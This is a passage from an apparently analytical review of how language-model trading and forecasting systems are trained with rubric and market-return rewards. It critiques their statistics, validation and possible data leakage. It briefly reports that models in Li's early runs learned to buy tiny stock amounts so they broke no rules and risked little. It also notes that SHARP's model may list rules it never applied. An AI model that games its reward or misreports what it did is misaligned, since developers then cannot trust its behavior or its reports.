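Selection is riskier than GRPO in one respect. GRPO compares a lucky thesis with others on the same prompt, and a thesis score can lower its advantage. Once a lucky thesis is selected, however, the model is trained to imitate it word for word. Requiring a thesis to pass the claims stage's faithfulness test as well as the direction test could reduce this risk, but Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they did this.

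### Two stages without supervised examples

*Towards Smarter Trading* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, describes a staged method that uses no example investment theses. Li trained two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO alone. The model gives its reasoning, its evidence and a complete order with the number of shares, a take-profit price and a stop-loss price.

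For the first 500 training steps, Li rewards the model equally for valid format, suitable length, agreement with the facts in the prompt, and compliance with trading rules such as staying within the available cash. The next 1,000 steps add a profit reward with a weight of 0.60, while rule compliance has a weight of 0.16 and the other three rewards have 0.08 each. The profit reward compares the account's value after five trading days with what it would have been without the trade. Unlike Xiao and colleagues, Li gives all the weights and makes clear that the second stage rewards both form and outcomes.

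Li reports that rewarding everything at once weakened the profit signal because almost every early answer was invalid. For example, in a hypothetical group of six answers, four are invalid and score −0.90 each, one is valid and profitable and scores 0.35, and one is valid but loses money and scores 0.05. The valid answers have advantages of 1.68 and 1.11, so training reinforces the losing trade about two-thirds as strongly as the profitable one. If the group contained only those two answers, their advantages would be 1 and −1, and training would discourage the losing trade.

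This argument for staging is clearer than any in the Trading-R0 account, but Li gives no figures for the one-stage run. The claim that almost every answer was invalid also seems too strong. In the final tests, 30.6% of the untrained Llama model's answers and 70.6% of the untrained Qwen model's passed every check. Staging may help Llama much more than Qwen.

Li's early runs also had a problem similar to Trading-R0's boilerplate. The models learned to buy tiny amounts of stock because these purchases broke no rules and risked almost nothing. Li had to add penalties for purchases below 2% of the account. A first stage that rewards only form can teach a model to do as little as possible, and the second stage starts from that behavior.

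The results do not clearly show that form came first:

| Llama-3.2-3B | Return over the test period | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.22% | 30.6% |
| Stage 1, then 500 steps of stage 2 | 1.33% | 34.3% |
| Stage 1, then 1,000 steps | 1.96% | 31.4% |
| Stage 1, then 2,000 steps | 1.31% | 51.3% |

After the full first stage and 1,000 steps of the second, Llama gave barely more valid answers than it had before training. Most of its improvement came later, when profit was already the main reward. For Qwen, the proportion of valid answers rose from 70.6% to 98.7%, which is much closer to what staging should achieve. Llama's main problem was arithmetic, and it often ordered more shares than it could afford. When Li retrained it with a simpler output without the number of shares, 73.3% of its answers were valid.

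Li concludes that the profit reward stops improving before the form rewards do, the opposite of what "easy to hard" implies. Li attributes this to the reward formula flattening out for large profits. That seems unlikely at the position sizes the reward favors, 5% to 15% of the account. If a position worth 10% of the account gains 5%, the account gains 0.5%, but the formula only starts to flatten near 2%. More probably, the model had already learned the little it could from noisy five-day returns. The differences in return are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, as Li acknowledges, so we can't tell from them which training length is best for profit. Holding all five test stocks equally would have returned 3.14%, more than any of these versions.

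### Does the order matter?

No finance paper discussed here compares teaching form first with teaching outcomes first. Some trading models are trained without separate stages. *AlphaQuanter* (2025) trains a trading agent on the sum of a market reward, a format score and a tool-use score, with extra weight on the market reward. Jiang and colleagues likewise combine portfolio results and the judge's penalty in a single reward for Alpha-R1. Combining the rewards therefore doesn't always make training fail, though both models have simpler outputs than a long investment thesis.

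The closest test comes from programming. *DHRCL* (2026) trains models to write code with rewards for valid syntax, successful execution, passing tests and a structure similar to the reference program's. Moving to the next stage when reward trends indicated that the model was ready worked better than a fixed mix or a preset schedule. The paper tests a reversed order for how it distributes credit among tokens, but not for the rewards. A program's test results are reliable enough for a developer to tell from the trend when the model has stopped improving, whereas returns are so noisy that a few good weeks could look like progress.

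*RESTL* (2025), a paper on translating ordinary language into formal logic, reversed the order of its training examples, not its rewards. One of its learned graders reached an average accuracy of 79.3% with easy examples first, 76.2% in random order and 73.9% with hard examples first. This somewhat supports starting with easy material, but the experiment didn't involve learning a format before an uncertain outcome.

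The first stage of training can reward more than form. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), the first of two GRPO stages rewards format, a correct initial answer and accurate self-checking together, and the second teaches the model to revise its answers. The paper separates the stages because learning all the skills at once gave entangled signals. A finance equivalent would reward the format and the decision together from the start and leave a harder skill, such as revising a thesis after finding contrary evidence, until later.

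A developer could also let the weights change automatically. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) reduces the weight of a reward as the model approaches that reward's maximum, so training shifts to what still needs improvement. For Trading-R1, this would move weight from structure to decisions without a fixed schedule. But the method is sensitive to noisy rewards, and a market reward can stay low because returns are hard to predict. The method would then keep giving more weight to the noisiest score and less to the form and evidence that the model had already learned.

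## Using later outcomes to test and revise the rubric

Trading-R1 and Trade-R1 keep the rubric fixed and use market returns to grade only the model. Suppose a rubric gives a point for citing an analyst's price target, and a thesis that earns this point leads to a losing purchase. The loss lowers the reward for that answer, but the next thesis that cites a price target still gets the point. Later returns can also be used to test the criterion itself. A developer would need to compare many theses, but if those that cite price targets lead to no better decisions than those that don't, the developer might drop the criterion or lower its weight.

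The rubrics in Trading-R1 and Trade-R1 score a finished thesis, but in SHARP "rubric" means a set of instructions that tells a language model how to make trading decisions. Chen and colleagues use profit and loss to revise those instructions. They don't train the model's weights, so SHARP has no hybrid reward, but it shows in detail what happens when returns are used as evidence for editing written criteria.

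### How SHARP revises its rules

Each rule has an identifier, a category, a condition and an action. One of the initial rules cuts the strength of a news signal by 70% when the stock has already moved more than 3% in the direction of the news over the past five days. Another cuts all bullish return estimates by 30% when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in American stocks, is above 25. Chen and colleagues start with six general rules and one to four more for each sector, and allow at most 18.

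They then run five rounds of revision, each with four steps:

1. A language model goes through a four-month training period day by day. For each stock, it reads the news, recent prices and market data, predicts a return, gives its confidence from 0 to 1 and lists the rules it used. A program multiplies the prediction by the confidence, buys the five stocks with the highest scores and bets against the five with the lowest.
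2. An "attribution agent", also a language model, examines the 20 days with the worst portfolio returns. It looks for errors that recur on at least three of them and links each one to a rule.
3. An "evolution agent" proposes up to three edits. It can change a rule, add one or remove one.
4. A program tests the edited rules on the month after the training period. It accepts them if their excess return is no more than 0.5 percentage points below the best so far.

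The rules with the best validation result then guide trading for two months without further changes. The procedure then moves forward two months and restarts from the initial rules, so no rule has more than five months of evidence to support it.

The second step depends on the model's own list of the rules it used. If VIX is at 30 and the model initially predicts a gain of 5%, the VIX rule should reduce that to 3.5%. But the model can list the rule and still predict 5%, because no program applies it. The attribution agent might then attribute the error to a rule that never took effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rule use is self-reported. A program could apply the numerical rules, leaving the language model only those that require reading the news.

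### What the worst days can show

In an example from the AI Tech sector, the portfolio lost 2.31% on May 16, 2025. The model had predicted a 5% gain for Nvidia, which had already risen 16.1% in five days, but the stock fell 2.8%. The attribution agent found the same error on 17 of the 20 worst days, when the model predicted gains for stocks that had already rallied on the same news. The proposed fix was to discount such news more heavily.

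Seventeen out of 20 sounds conclusive, but the agent doesn't see the other 60 or so days of the training period. If the model bought recently rallied stocks on 85% of all days, one would expect to find them on 17 of any 20. Those purchases may even have made money overall. In the revised AI Tech rules that Chen and colleagues present, a recent rally is a reason to buy, which is the opposite of what the agent concluded from the worst days. (The example and the revised rules may come from different models or periods.)

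Requiring an error to recur on three days doesn't help much either. A feature that appears on 20% of all days and has no effect on returns has a 79% chance of appearing on at least three of the 20 worst days. Showing the agent 20 ordinary days as well would let it check whether the supposed error is more common on the worst days.

Chen and colleagues also expect the focus on bad days to limit severe losses, but the evidence is mixed. For the two models with full results, revision reduced maximum drawdown in four of the six combinations of model and sector. For GPT-4.1-mini in AI Tech, however, maximum drawdown rose from 19.2% to 27.3%.

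### What one validation month can show

The tolerance of 0.5 points lets the search continue from rules that scored slightly worse than the best so far. This does little harm. New rules are always compared with the best result, so small declines can't accumulate from round to round, and only the best-scoring rules go on to the test.

The bigger problem is that the validation period is too short. SHARP's reported return and Sharpe ratio for GPT-4o-mini in AI Tech imply a daily standard deviation of about 1.6%, or 7.3% over a month of 21 trading days. Portfolios built from two versions of the rules share many stocks, so the difference between their returns is less noisy. But if those returns have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, still more than six times the tolerance.

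An edit that truly lowers performance by one point a month would then pass 44% of the time, compared with 38% without the tolerance. Picking the best of several versions adds another bias. If the initial rules and all five revisions were equally good, the highest-scoring of the six would beat their average by about 2.9 points in the validation month by luck alone.

### Results by sector and model

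Chen and colleagues test SHARP on three groups of 16 stocks, with data from April 2025 to March 2026. Amazon and Tesla each appear in two groups, so there are 46 different companies. The three test windows add up to about 122 trading days. Returns are net of a 0.05% trading cost for each new position.

| Model | Rules | AI Tech | Biotech | Consumer Discretionary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
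| GPT-4o-mini | Initial | 7.3% | −8.7% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Revised | 33.2% | 12.7% | 16.8% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Initial | −6.4% | 6.2% | −12.9% | −4.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Revised | 22.9% | 17.8% | −0.5% | 13.4% |

Revision improved the return in all six cases, by 12 to 29 points. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, gained 9.8 and 12.9 points on average. The consistency is encouraging, but the models traded the same stocks on the same days, so the results are not independent. Chen and colleagues call the results directional evidence because they have only three test windows.

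They also test whether the rule format matters by letting the model rewrite the whole prompt freely instead of making separate edits, while keeping the same starting rules and the same attribution and validation steps. With this change, GPT-4o-mini's return in AI Tech fell from 33.2% to −12.1%. In a printed example with GPT-4.1-mini, the separate rules turned into flowing prose over five rounds and their thresholds drifted. The discount for other news around earnings reports went from 50% to about 70%, with no record of why.

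Chen and colleagues conclude that structure keeps revision from going wrong. But their experiment changes two things at once, because a free rewrite lacks that structure and can also alter far more than three rules per round. A version that allowed only three changes per round to ordinary sentences would show which difference matters. Free text also does not always fail. FinCon, an earlier trading system that revises its investment beliefs this way, earned 14.8% in AI Tech with the same model and beat SHARP in Biotech, 18.8% to 12.7%.

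The free-form version's 12.1% loss in the test is also evidence against the validation step. The initial rules, which were always available as a fallback, earned 7.3% in the same test. The rewritten prompts must therefore have done better than those rules in the validation month, then about 19 points worse in the test.

### How much data it takes to drop one criterion

A developer can test a trading rule by deleting it and rerunning the same days. Deleting a criterion from a thesis rubric, however, changes no decisions until the developer retrains the model. To test a criterion without retraining, the developer can compare the returns of existing theses that meet it with the returns of those that don't.

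Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 6%, as in the earlier example, and meeting the criterion goes with a 0.5% higher return on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6 / 0.5)² ≈ 2,260

independent decisions. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Less favorable assumptions raise the total quickly:

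| Difference in return | Share of theses that meet the criterion | Total decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 4,520 |
| 0.5%, corrected for 20 tests | 50% | 8,600 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 12,600 |
| 0.5% | 98% | 57,700 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 113,000 |

Even a difference of 0.5% per ten-day period is a lot to expect from a single criterion, because it compounds to about 13% a year.

The rows for 90% and 98% show why it's hard to revise a rubric during training. As the model learns to meet a criterion, fewer theses fail it, leaving few to compare with those that pass. A developer should therefore test criteria on theses from the untrained model or from early in training. But a criterion that predicts returns in those theses may stop doing so once the model has learned to satisfy it for the reward. Changing the rubric partway through training also makes it impossible to compare scores from before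 and after the change.

Testing many criteria produces false findings. At the 5% level, 20 useless criteria will yield one apparent success on average, and the chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent. Dividing the significance level by 20 fixes this but nearly doubles the data needed. Too little data can lead a developer to drop useful criteria. With 250 theses in each group, a criterion with a real 0.5% advantage would fail the test 85% of the time.

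Scores on different criteria also tend to rise and fall together. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a benchmark outside finance, five criteria behaved like only two or three underlying traits across 210 attempts. Even the least correlated pair, accurate data and usable presentation, had a correlation of 0.45. If two investment criteria have a correlation of 0.7, separating their effects takes about twice as much data as testing either alone.

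A criterion can also pick out a type of company instead of good reasoning. A thesis can cite a price-earnings ratio only if the company has earnings, so theses that meet a criterion requiring that ratio will cover fewer young, unprofitable companies. If those companies happen to rise, the criterion looks harmful. Comparing theses about similar companies on the same day would reduce this problem.

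Trading rules take much less data to test because portfolios with and without a rule can be compared over the same days. If the two portfolios have a correlation of 0.9, about 226 independent pairs of ten-day returns are enough to detect a 0.5% difference. Chen and colleagues could have tested rules one at a time this way, but they instead ablated parts of the revision process.

### Overlapping returns and changing markets

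These calculations require decisions with independent outcomes, so purchases of the same stock with overlapping holding periods add little. With non-overlapping ten-day periods, a single stock would take about 180 years to provide 4,520 outcomes. Trading-R1's 14 securities would take about nine years with seven-day periods, even if their excess returns were independent. Adding companies is the practical way to get more data, although the returns of companies in the same industry still move together.

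Overlap also affects how developers divide the data. If they choose criteria using returns up to June 30 and start the test on July 1, the outcomes of the last decisions in the first period extend into the second. A ten-day gap between the periods prevents this.

Using nine years of data creates a different problem, because a criterion's value may change over that time. For example, SHARP's rule about news already in the price was revised differently for each sector. In AI Tech, where prices kept rising in 2025, it became a reason to buy. In Biotech, it was limited to large moves after decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. In Consumer Discretionary, the discount was suspended when a stock had moved against positive news. Each version may be right for its sector or may only fit the period. If a criterion adds 0.5% in one market and subtracts 0.5% in another, a long test will show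 no effect, while a short test will show whichever effect applied at the time.

### Criteria that need not predict returns

Some criteria belong in a rubric even if they don't predict returns. One is that a thesis should not invent quotations. In a small sample, theses with invented quotations could earn higher returns by luck, and a developer who removed criteria based only on returns would then stop penalizing them. Criteria that help a reader check the argument, such as naming the source of a figure or disclosing the main risk, also belong in the rubric. Xiao and colleagues give readability priority over small gains in performance, so testing their structure reward against returns could not show that it had failed.

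It makes sense for developers to label each criterion by its purpose before looking at any returns. Criteria meant to keep the thesis honest or help the reader stay in the rubric regardless of returns, and developers can judge them by checking sources or asking readers. The rest, such as a preference for theses with a near-term catalyst, are claims about what makes money and should be tested against returns.

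### Echo: choosing a rubric by forecasting results

The clearest case of choosing a training rubric by outcomes comes from general forecasting. The Chinese company UniPat AI trains EchoZ-1.0, a model that predicts events in politics, economics, sports and other fields. According to Machine Heart's *Echo*, language models write candidate rubrics that score a forecaster's reasoning from 1 to 5, for instance on whether it considers outside events that could trigger a change. A search then refines the rubrics separately for each field, so that the ranking of forecasters by rubric score matches their ranking by accuracy as closely as possible. The winning rubric is then used to help train the model.

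The accuracy ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates scores after head-to-head contests. It compares two models only when they forecast the same question at the same time. The search measures agreement between rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

UniPat AI's leaderboard has 12 models. If the search used only those, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the scores from an unrelated rubric would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.30. The best of 20 such rubrics would reach about 0.56 by chance. A larger pool of forecasters, or a final check on forecasters the search had not used, would guard against choosing a rubric because of a chance correlation.

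A high correlation could also be real but irrelevant to training. Stronger models probably write better explanations and make better forecasts, so a rubric that rewards clear writing could rank them correctly even if teaching one model to write more clearly would not improve its forecasts.

The published results don't show whether the search helped, because they don't compare the searched rubric with one that a person wrote. EchoZ-1.0 led the leaderboard in March 2026 with a rating of 1034.2, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1032.2. On the usual Elo scale, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of contests. In a sponsored press release, UniPat AI (2026) reports that four of five trading agents using the model made money on Polymarket in a one-week trial.

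Training a model on a rubric and then measuring its forecasts tests the training method as well as the rubric, and the method can matter as much. In one experiment, Chai and colleagues gave each research attempt a single score from their rubric. The untrained model answered 88 of 126 Polymarket questions correctly. Training with Proximal Policy Optimization lowered that to 82, while GRPO with the same rubric raised it to 93.

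Chai and colleagues also prove that rubric rewards can remove the noise of later events without changing the average training update. The proof assumes that the rubric is calibrated, meaning that its score equals the expected outcome reward given the research so far. Checking that assumption requires outcomes, even if the rubric doesn't use them during training.

### Checking a rubric against estimated profit

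*GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026) compares a training rubric with business results. The researchers work at Intuit, which makes accounting software, and train a 27-billion-parameter model to advise businesses on raising gross profit rather than on investing.

The judge model checks ten yes-or-no criteria, including whether the response cites a number from the accounts, acknowledges the main risk and estimates the effect of its advice. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus a small penalty for overlong reasoning. If the judge considers the advice seriously harmful, the score before that penalty is zero. The reward does not depend on actual profits.

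After training, Ben Shoham and colleagues use past business records to estimate whether the advice would have helped. A separate language model matches each recommendation to one of 60 business actions. For each action, they compare businesses that took it with businesses that did something else. Each business contributes an estimate of the action's effect:

φ = (μ₁ − μ₀) + (A/e)(Y − μ₁) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − μ₀)

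Here Y is the actual growth in gross profit over the year. A is 1 if the business took the action and 0 if not, and e is its estimated probability of taking it. The models predict growth of μ₁ with the action and μ₀ without it. Suppose these predictions are 8% and 5%, and a business with an estimated 25% chance of taking the action takes it and grows by 10%. Its φ is 3 + (10 − 8) / 0.25 = 11 percentage points. Single values are noisy, but their average is correct if either the growth predictions or the probabilities are right, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust.

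Each new recommendation then gets the average effect for its action among businesses with a similar probability of taking it.

| Model | Rubric score out of 10 | Estimated lift in growth | Advice with a negative estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3.5-27B | 9.51 | 0.0228 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.0104 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.0082 | 32.7% |
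| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.0028 | 32.0% |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-27B | 8.46 | 0.0170 | 19.4% |

Among the five models that had not trained on the rubric, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.3, so a search like Echo's would probably reject this rubric. Yet training on it raised Qwen's estimated lift by 34%. Five models are too few to say much about the correlation, but this case shows that training on a rubric can improve a model even when the rubric ranks different models badly.

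The estimated effects may be biased because businesses that take a certain action may already be doing better in ways the records don't capture. The check also excludes advice that matches none of the 60 actions, and it doesn't measure how well a recommendation is argued. The confidence intervals are narrow partly because they cover only variation between five runs. Every run uses the same table of estimated effects, so an error in that table would not widen the intervals. Ben Shoham and colleagues interpret the disagreement between the rankings as a sign that the two measures are distinct, and they leave the rubric unchanged.

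*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), which uses biology tasks whose final answers a program can check, found a correlation of 0.34 between rubric scores and success on the same task. In finance, a criterion with a 0.5% edge and a 6% standard deviation would have a correlation of about 0.04 with returns.

A summary of *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* reports a much higher figure, a correlation of 0.72 between the judges' scores and the Sharpe ratio. Market conditions may explain part of this correlation, since scores for risk calibration and adaptation fell in volatile periods, when Sharpe ratios may well have fallen too. The judges also traced how earlier decisions led to later consequences, so their scores may partly reflect results they had already seen.

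### No finance model yet closes the loop

A closed loop would use returns to revise the thesis rubric and then retrain the model on the revised version. None of the finance models described so far does this. Trading-R1 and Trade-R1 never revise their rubrics, and SHARP does not train a model.

Trade-R1 would be a good place to start because its training already produces three judge scores and a ten-day excess return for each of nearly 29,000 theses. Sun and colleagues could test whether the scores for factuality, deduction or consistency predict returns among theses written on the same day, using answers from early in training, before the scores cluster near 1. The theses cover only about 24 separate ten-day periods, so a weak result would not justify dropping a score. If deduction failed to predict returns in a larger test, the next step would be to train one model with it and one without,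 and compare them on a later period not used in the earlier tests. Factuality should stay in the rubric whether or not it predicts returns.

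## What the reported trading results show

Xiao and colleagues mostly compare Trading-R1 with general-purpose language models, which tests their training method as a whole. Sun and colleagues also train the same model on returns alone, so their results can show whether adding a thesis score improved its trading. Both backtests cover only a few months.

### Trading-R1 on six securities

Xiao and colleagues tested Trading-R1, a version of Qwen3-4B, on five large technology companies and SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500, from June 1 to August 31, 2024. They compared it with ten other models and with two partial versions of Trading-R1, one trained only with supervised fine-tuning and the other only with reinforcement learning. The table gives the three-month return in percent, with the annualized Sharpe ratio in parentheses. The averages are simple means of the six columns.

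| Model | Nvidia | Apple | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | SPY | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading-R1 | 8.08 (2.72) | 5.82 (1.80) | 2.38 (0.87) | 5.39 (1.72) | 5.12 (0.86) | 3.34 (1.60) | 5.0 (1.60) |
| Fine-tuning only | 7.42 (2.72) | −2.37 (−1.27) | −0.24 (−0.64) | 1.93 (0.36) | 2.52 (0.54) | 1.78 (0.86) | 1.8 (0.43) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.27 (1.25) | 4.04 (1.14) | −0.18 (−0.81) | −0.05 (−0.29) | −0.18 (−0.36) | 1.85 (1.00) | 1.5 (0.32) |
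| GPT-4.1 | 3.15 (0.85) | 4.02 (1.24) | 2.30 (0.97) | 3.80 (1.15) | 5.63 (1.59) | 0.35 (−0.74) | 3.2 (0.84) |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.65 (−0.16) | 6.73 (1.78) | 1.58 (0.54) | −0.89 (−0.61) | 3.21 (1.01) | 1.27 (0.27) | 2.1 (0.47) |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.74 (0.27) | 0.62 (−0.12) | 2.14 (1.29) | 5.61 (2.12) | −1.23 (−0.58) | 2.32 (1.87) | 1.9 (0.81) |
| Qwen-4B | −1.59 (−1.62) | −0.81 (−0.92) | −1.45 (−1.28) | −2.90 (−1.13) | 1.32 (0.14) | −1.33 (−3.37) | −1.1 (−1.36) |

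Trading-R1 has the best average, which is impressive for a model with 4 billion parameters, but it does not beat the other models on every security. It has the highest return on Nvidia, Microsoft and SPY, while Llama 3.3 has the highest return on Apple, Qwen3-32B on Amazon and GPT-4.1 on Meta. Qwen3-32B has the best Sharpe ratio on Microsoft, Amazon and SPY, and GPT-4.1 has the best on Meta.

The paper also gives two Sharpe ratios for Trading-R1 on Nvidia, 2.72 in the table and 1.88 in the text. The version with only fine-tuning also has a ratio of 2.72, although its return is different and its maximum drawdown is 2.01%, compared with 3.80% for Trading-R1. Someone may have copied the number from the fine-tuned version's row. If 1.88 is correct, the fine-tuned version has the best Sharpe ratio on Nvidia, and Trading-R1 has the best ratio only on Apple, by 1.80 to 1.78.

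The claim of lower drawdowns is even weaker. Xiao and colleagues compare Trading-R1's 3.68% drawdown on Apple with o4-mini's 7.88%, the largest drawdown in either table. GPT-4.1 had a smaller drawdown than Trading-R1 on five of the six securities, and its average was 2.2%, compared with 3.1% for Trading-R1.

The two partial versions average 1.8% and 1.5%, well below the full model's 5.0%. This is some evidence that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning work better together, but it is little evidence of what the hybrid reward contributes, because Xiao and colleagues did not train a version without the structure and evidence rewards. A model with the same fine-tuning and only the decision reward might have traded just as well, or better.

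The results also lack a comparison with an investor who simply held each security. The S&P 500 rose by about 7% over those three months, roughly twice Trading-R1's return on SPY. That comparison is a little unfair to Trading-R1, which seems to have taken small positions. Its returns and Sharpe ratios imply an annual volatility of about 10% on Amazon and 6% on Microsoft. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports average volatilities of 31% and 22% for holding those two stocks between 2004 and 2024. An investor with a third of their money in Amazon and the rest in cash would also have had small drawdowns, without any skill at managing risk.

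### The error in a three-month Sharpe ratio

A Sharpe ratio calculated from a short period is very imprecise. If daily returns are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of the annualized ratio is approximately

SE = √252 × √((1 + S²/2) / n),

where S is the daily Sharpe ratio and n is the number of trading days. June to August 2024 had 63 trading days. For Trading-R1 on Nvidia, S is 2.72/√252, or 0.17, so S²/2 is only about 0.015 and hardly matters. The standard error is therefore about √(252/63), which is 2.0.

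The 95% confidence interval for the Nvidia Sharpe ratio runs from −1.2 to 6.7, a range that includes both losing money and doing better than almost any fund has sustained. Every other Sharpe ratio in the table has about the same error, so differences on a single security, such as 1.80 against GPT-4.1's 1.24 on Apple, are much too small to rank the models.

Averaging over six securities reduces the uncertainty only a little. If the six strategies had independent returns, the standard error of Trading-R1's average Sharpe ratio would be 0.8. If their returns had a correlation of 0.4, it would be 1.4. Under these assumptions, the average of 1.60 is between one and two standard errors above zero. Trading-R1's lead of 0.75 over GPT-4.1 is less than one standard error if the two models' returns on the same security have a correlation of 0.5.

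The hit rate, the share of trades in the right direction, is no more conclusive. Trading-R1 averages 62% and GPT-4.1 59%. With 50 trades on one security, a hit rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Xiao and colleagues also report only one result per model and security, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary if the model traded the same days again.

Only a longer trading period substantially reduces the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio, which is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years. It therefore takes about four years of trading to show that a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has a ratio above zero.

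### Were the test months held out?

Xiao and colleagues say they excluded the test period, June to August 2024, from the training data, but the corpus size they report is too large for that. They describe 100,000 training examples, which is close to the 99,120 samples that all 354 trading days from January 2024 to May 2025 would give. Removing the 63 test days would leave 81,480.

The corpus count may include test months that were removed before training. If those months were not removed, the model trained on the correct labels for the days it was tested on.

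*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much that could matter. The study fine-tuned two open models on data for 30 large American companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 54.7% to 76.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. On data from outside the training set, the models lost 21.5% and 18.1% of their original accuracy, so the gains measured inside the training period were misleading.

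Removing the test months from Trading-R1's training data would not remove all look-ahead leakage either, because the data continue for nine months after the test. A training prompt from early September 2024 can include news from the previous 30 days, so the model may have trained on news from August. It could also have learned from the later months which companies went on to do well. The base model, Qwen3-4B, came out in April 2025, so its pretraining data may also describe what happened to these stocks in the summer of 2024. Xiao and colleagues say that each backtest prompt contains only information available on that day, but this does not restrict what the model learned in training.

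A test that began in June 2025, after the last training date, would have avoided these problems. It would have shown whether following the training labels made money in a new period, though not whether those labels used past or future returns.

### Trade-R1 in China and the United States

The timing of Trade-R1's test is much cleaner. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested it from July to October 2025, after the base model's release. They also tested it on American stocks, which they had not used in training. However, unless they left a gap between the training and test periods, the ten-day returns for the last training decisions extend into the test period.

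Each day, the backtest collects the model's picks under many investment styles and weights each stock by its market capitalization times the number of answers that chose it. (The paper gives the number of answers as 15 in one place and 30 in another.) It then replaces a tenth of the portfolio with these picks and holds them for ten days. Combining so many answers smooths out individual mistakes, so the results reflect the combined picks rather than a typical thesis.

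The table gives averages over five random seeds for the versions of Qwen3-8B, with standard deviations for the returns.

| Model | China: return | China: Sharpe | China: maximum drawdown | US: return | US: Sharpe | US: maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.91% | 3.31 | 4.15% | 10.43% | 2.42 | 2.98% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 32.60% ± 2.62 | 2.79 | 9.84% | 16.90% ± 4.01 | 2.18 | 5.06% |
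| Return-only | 37.62% ± 1.77 | 3.03 | 10.86% | 12.63% ± 1.23 | 1.71 | 5.61% |
| Fixed bonus | 39.38% ± 1.19 | 3.07 | 11.97% | 11.40% ± 2.75 | 1.47 | 5.88% |
| Gate | 37.76% ± 1.65 | 3.04 | 12.04% | 15.34% ± 4.29 | 1.95 | 5.40% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.15% | 2.58 | 9.41% | 18.37% | 2.57 | 4.52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.86% | 2.78 | 6.73% | 20.24% | 3.11 | 3.99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.80% | 2.70 | 9.79% | 21.30% | 2.66 | 5.78% |

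On Chinese stocks, the three trained versions earned about twice as much as the index, but most of that lead was there before training. The untrained model beat the index by 14.7 points, and training added 5.0 to 6.8 more.

The Chinese index also had the highest Sharpe ratio because it was much less volatile. The returns and Sharpe ratios imply an annual volatility of about 15% for the index and 34% for the gated model. Doubling an investment in the index with borrowed money would have returned about 38% before interest, the same as the gated model, with a maximum drawdown of about 8% instead of 12%. The model's whole lead over the index could therefore come from taking more risk in a rising market. The return-only model's implied volatility is also about 34%, so these figures provide no evidence that the gate led to riskier portfolios than return-only training did.

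In the United States, the gated model earned more than the other trained versions, which Sun and colleagues present as superior generalization. But it earned less than the untrained model, and all three trained versions had a lower Sharpe ratio than the S&P 500 and did worse than the general-purpose models. The results suggest that training on Chinese returns may have made the model worse at choosing American stocks and that the gate may have limited the damage. Limiting the damage would still be useful, but it is different from learning a skill that works in both markets.

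### What the five seeds can distinguish

The standard deviations help show which of these gaps are larger than the variation between seeds. For two versions with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and five seeds each, the standard error of the gap is √((s₁² + s₂²)/5). With so few seeds, the gap must be about 2.3 to 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level.

| Market | Comparison | Gap in return, points | Standard error | Ratio |
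|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Return-only minus untrained | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| China | Gate minus untrained | 5.2 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| China | Fixed bonus minus return-only | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| China | Gate minus return-only | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| US | Gate minus return-only | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| US | Gate minus fixed bonus | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| US | Gate minus untrained | −1.6 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| US | Return-only minus untrained | −4.3 | 1.9 | −2.3 |
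| US | Fixed bonus minus untrained | −5.5 | 2.2 | −2.5 |

Training clearly raised returns in China over this period. In the United States, only the fixed bonus did significantly worse than no training, and that result would not be significant after correcting for the nine comparisons made. Neither hybrid reward can be distinguished from return-only training in either market, so adding the thesis score did not visibly raise or lower returns.

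Changing the text given to the judge model made a much larger difference. When Sun and colleagues gave the judge the whole prompt instead of the retrieved passages, the gated model's return in China fell from 37.76% to 26.45%, with standard deviations of 1.65 and 0.79 points. This was below the untrained model's return, so training on a hybrid reward with a poor judge can apparently be worse than no training. But the Sharpe ratio fell only from 3.04 to 2.91, so the model trained with the weaker judge may mostly have chosen less volatile stocks.

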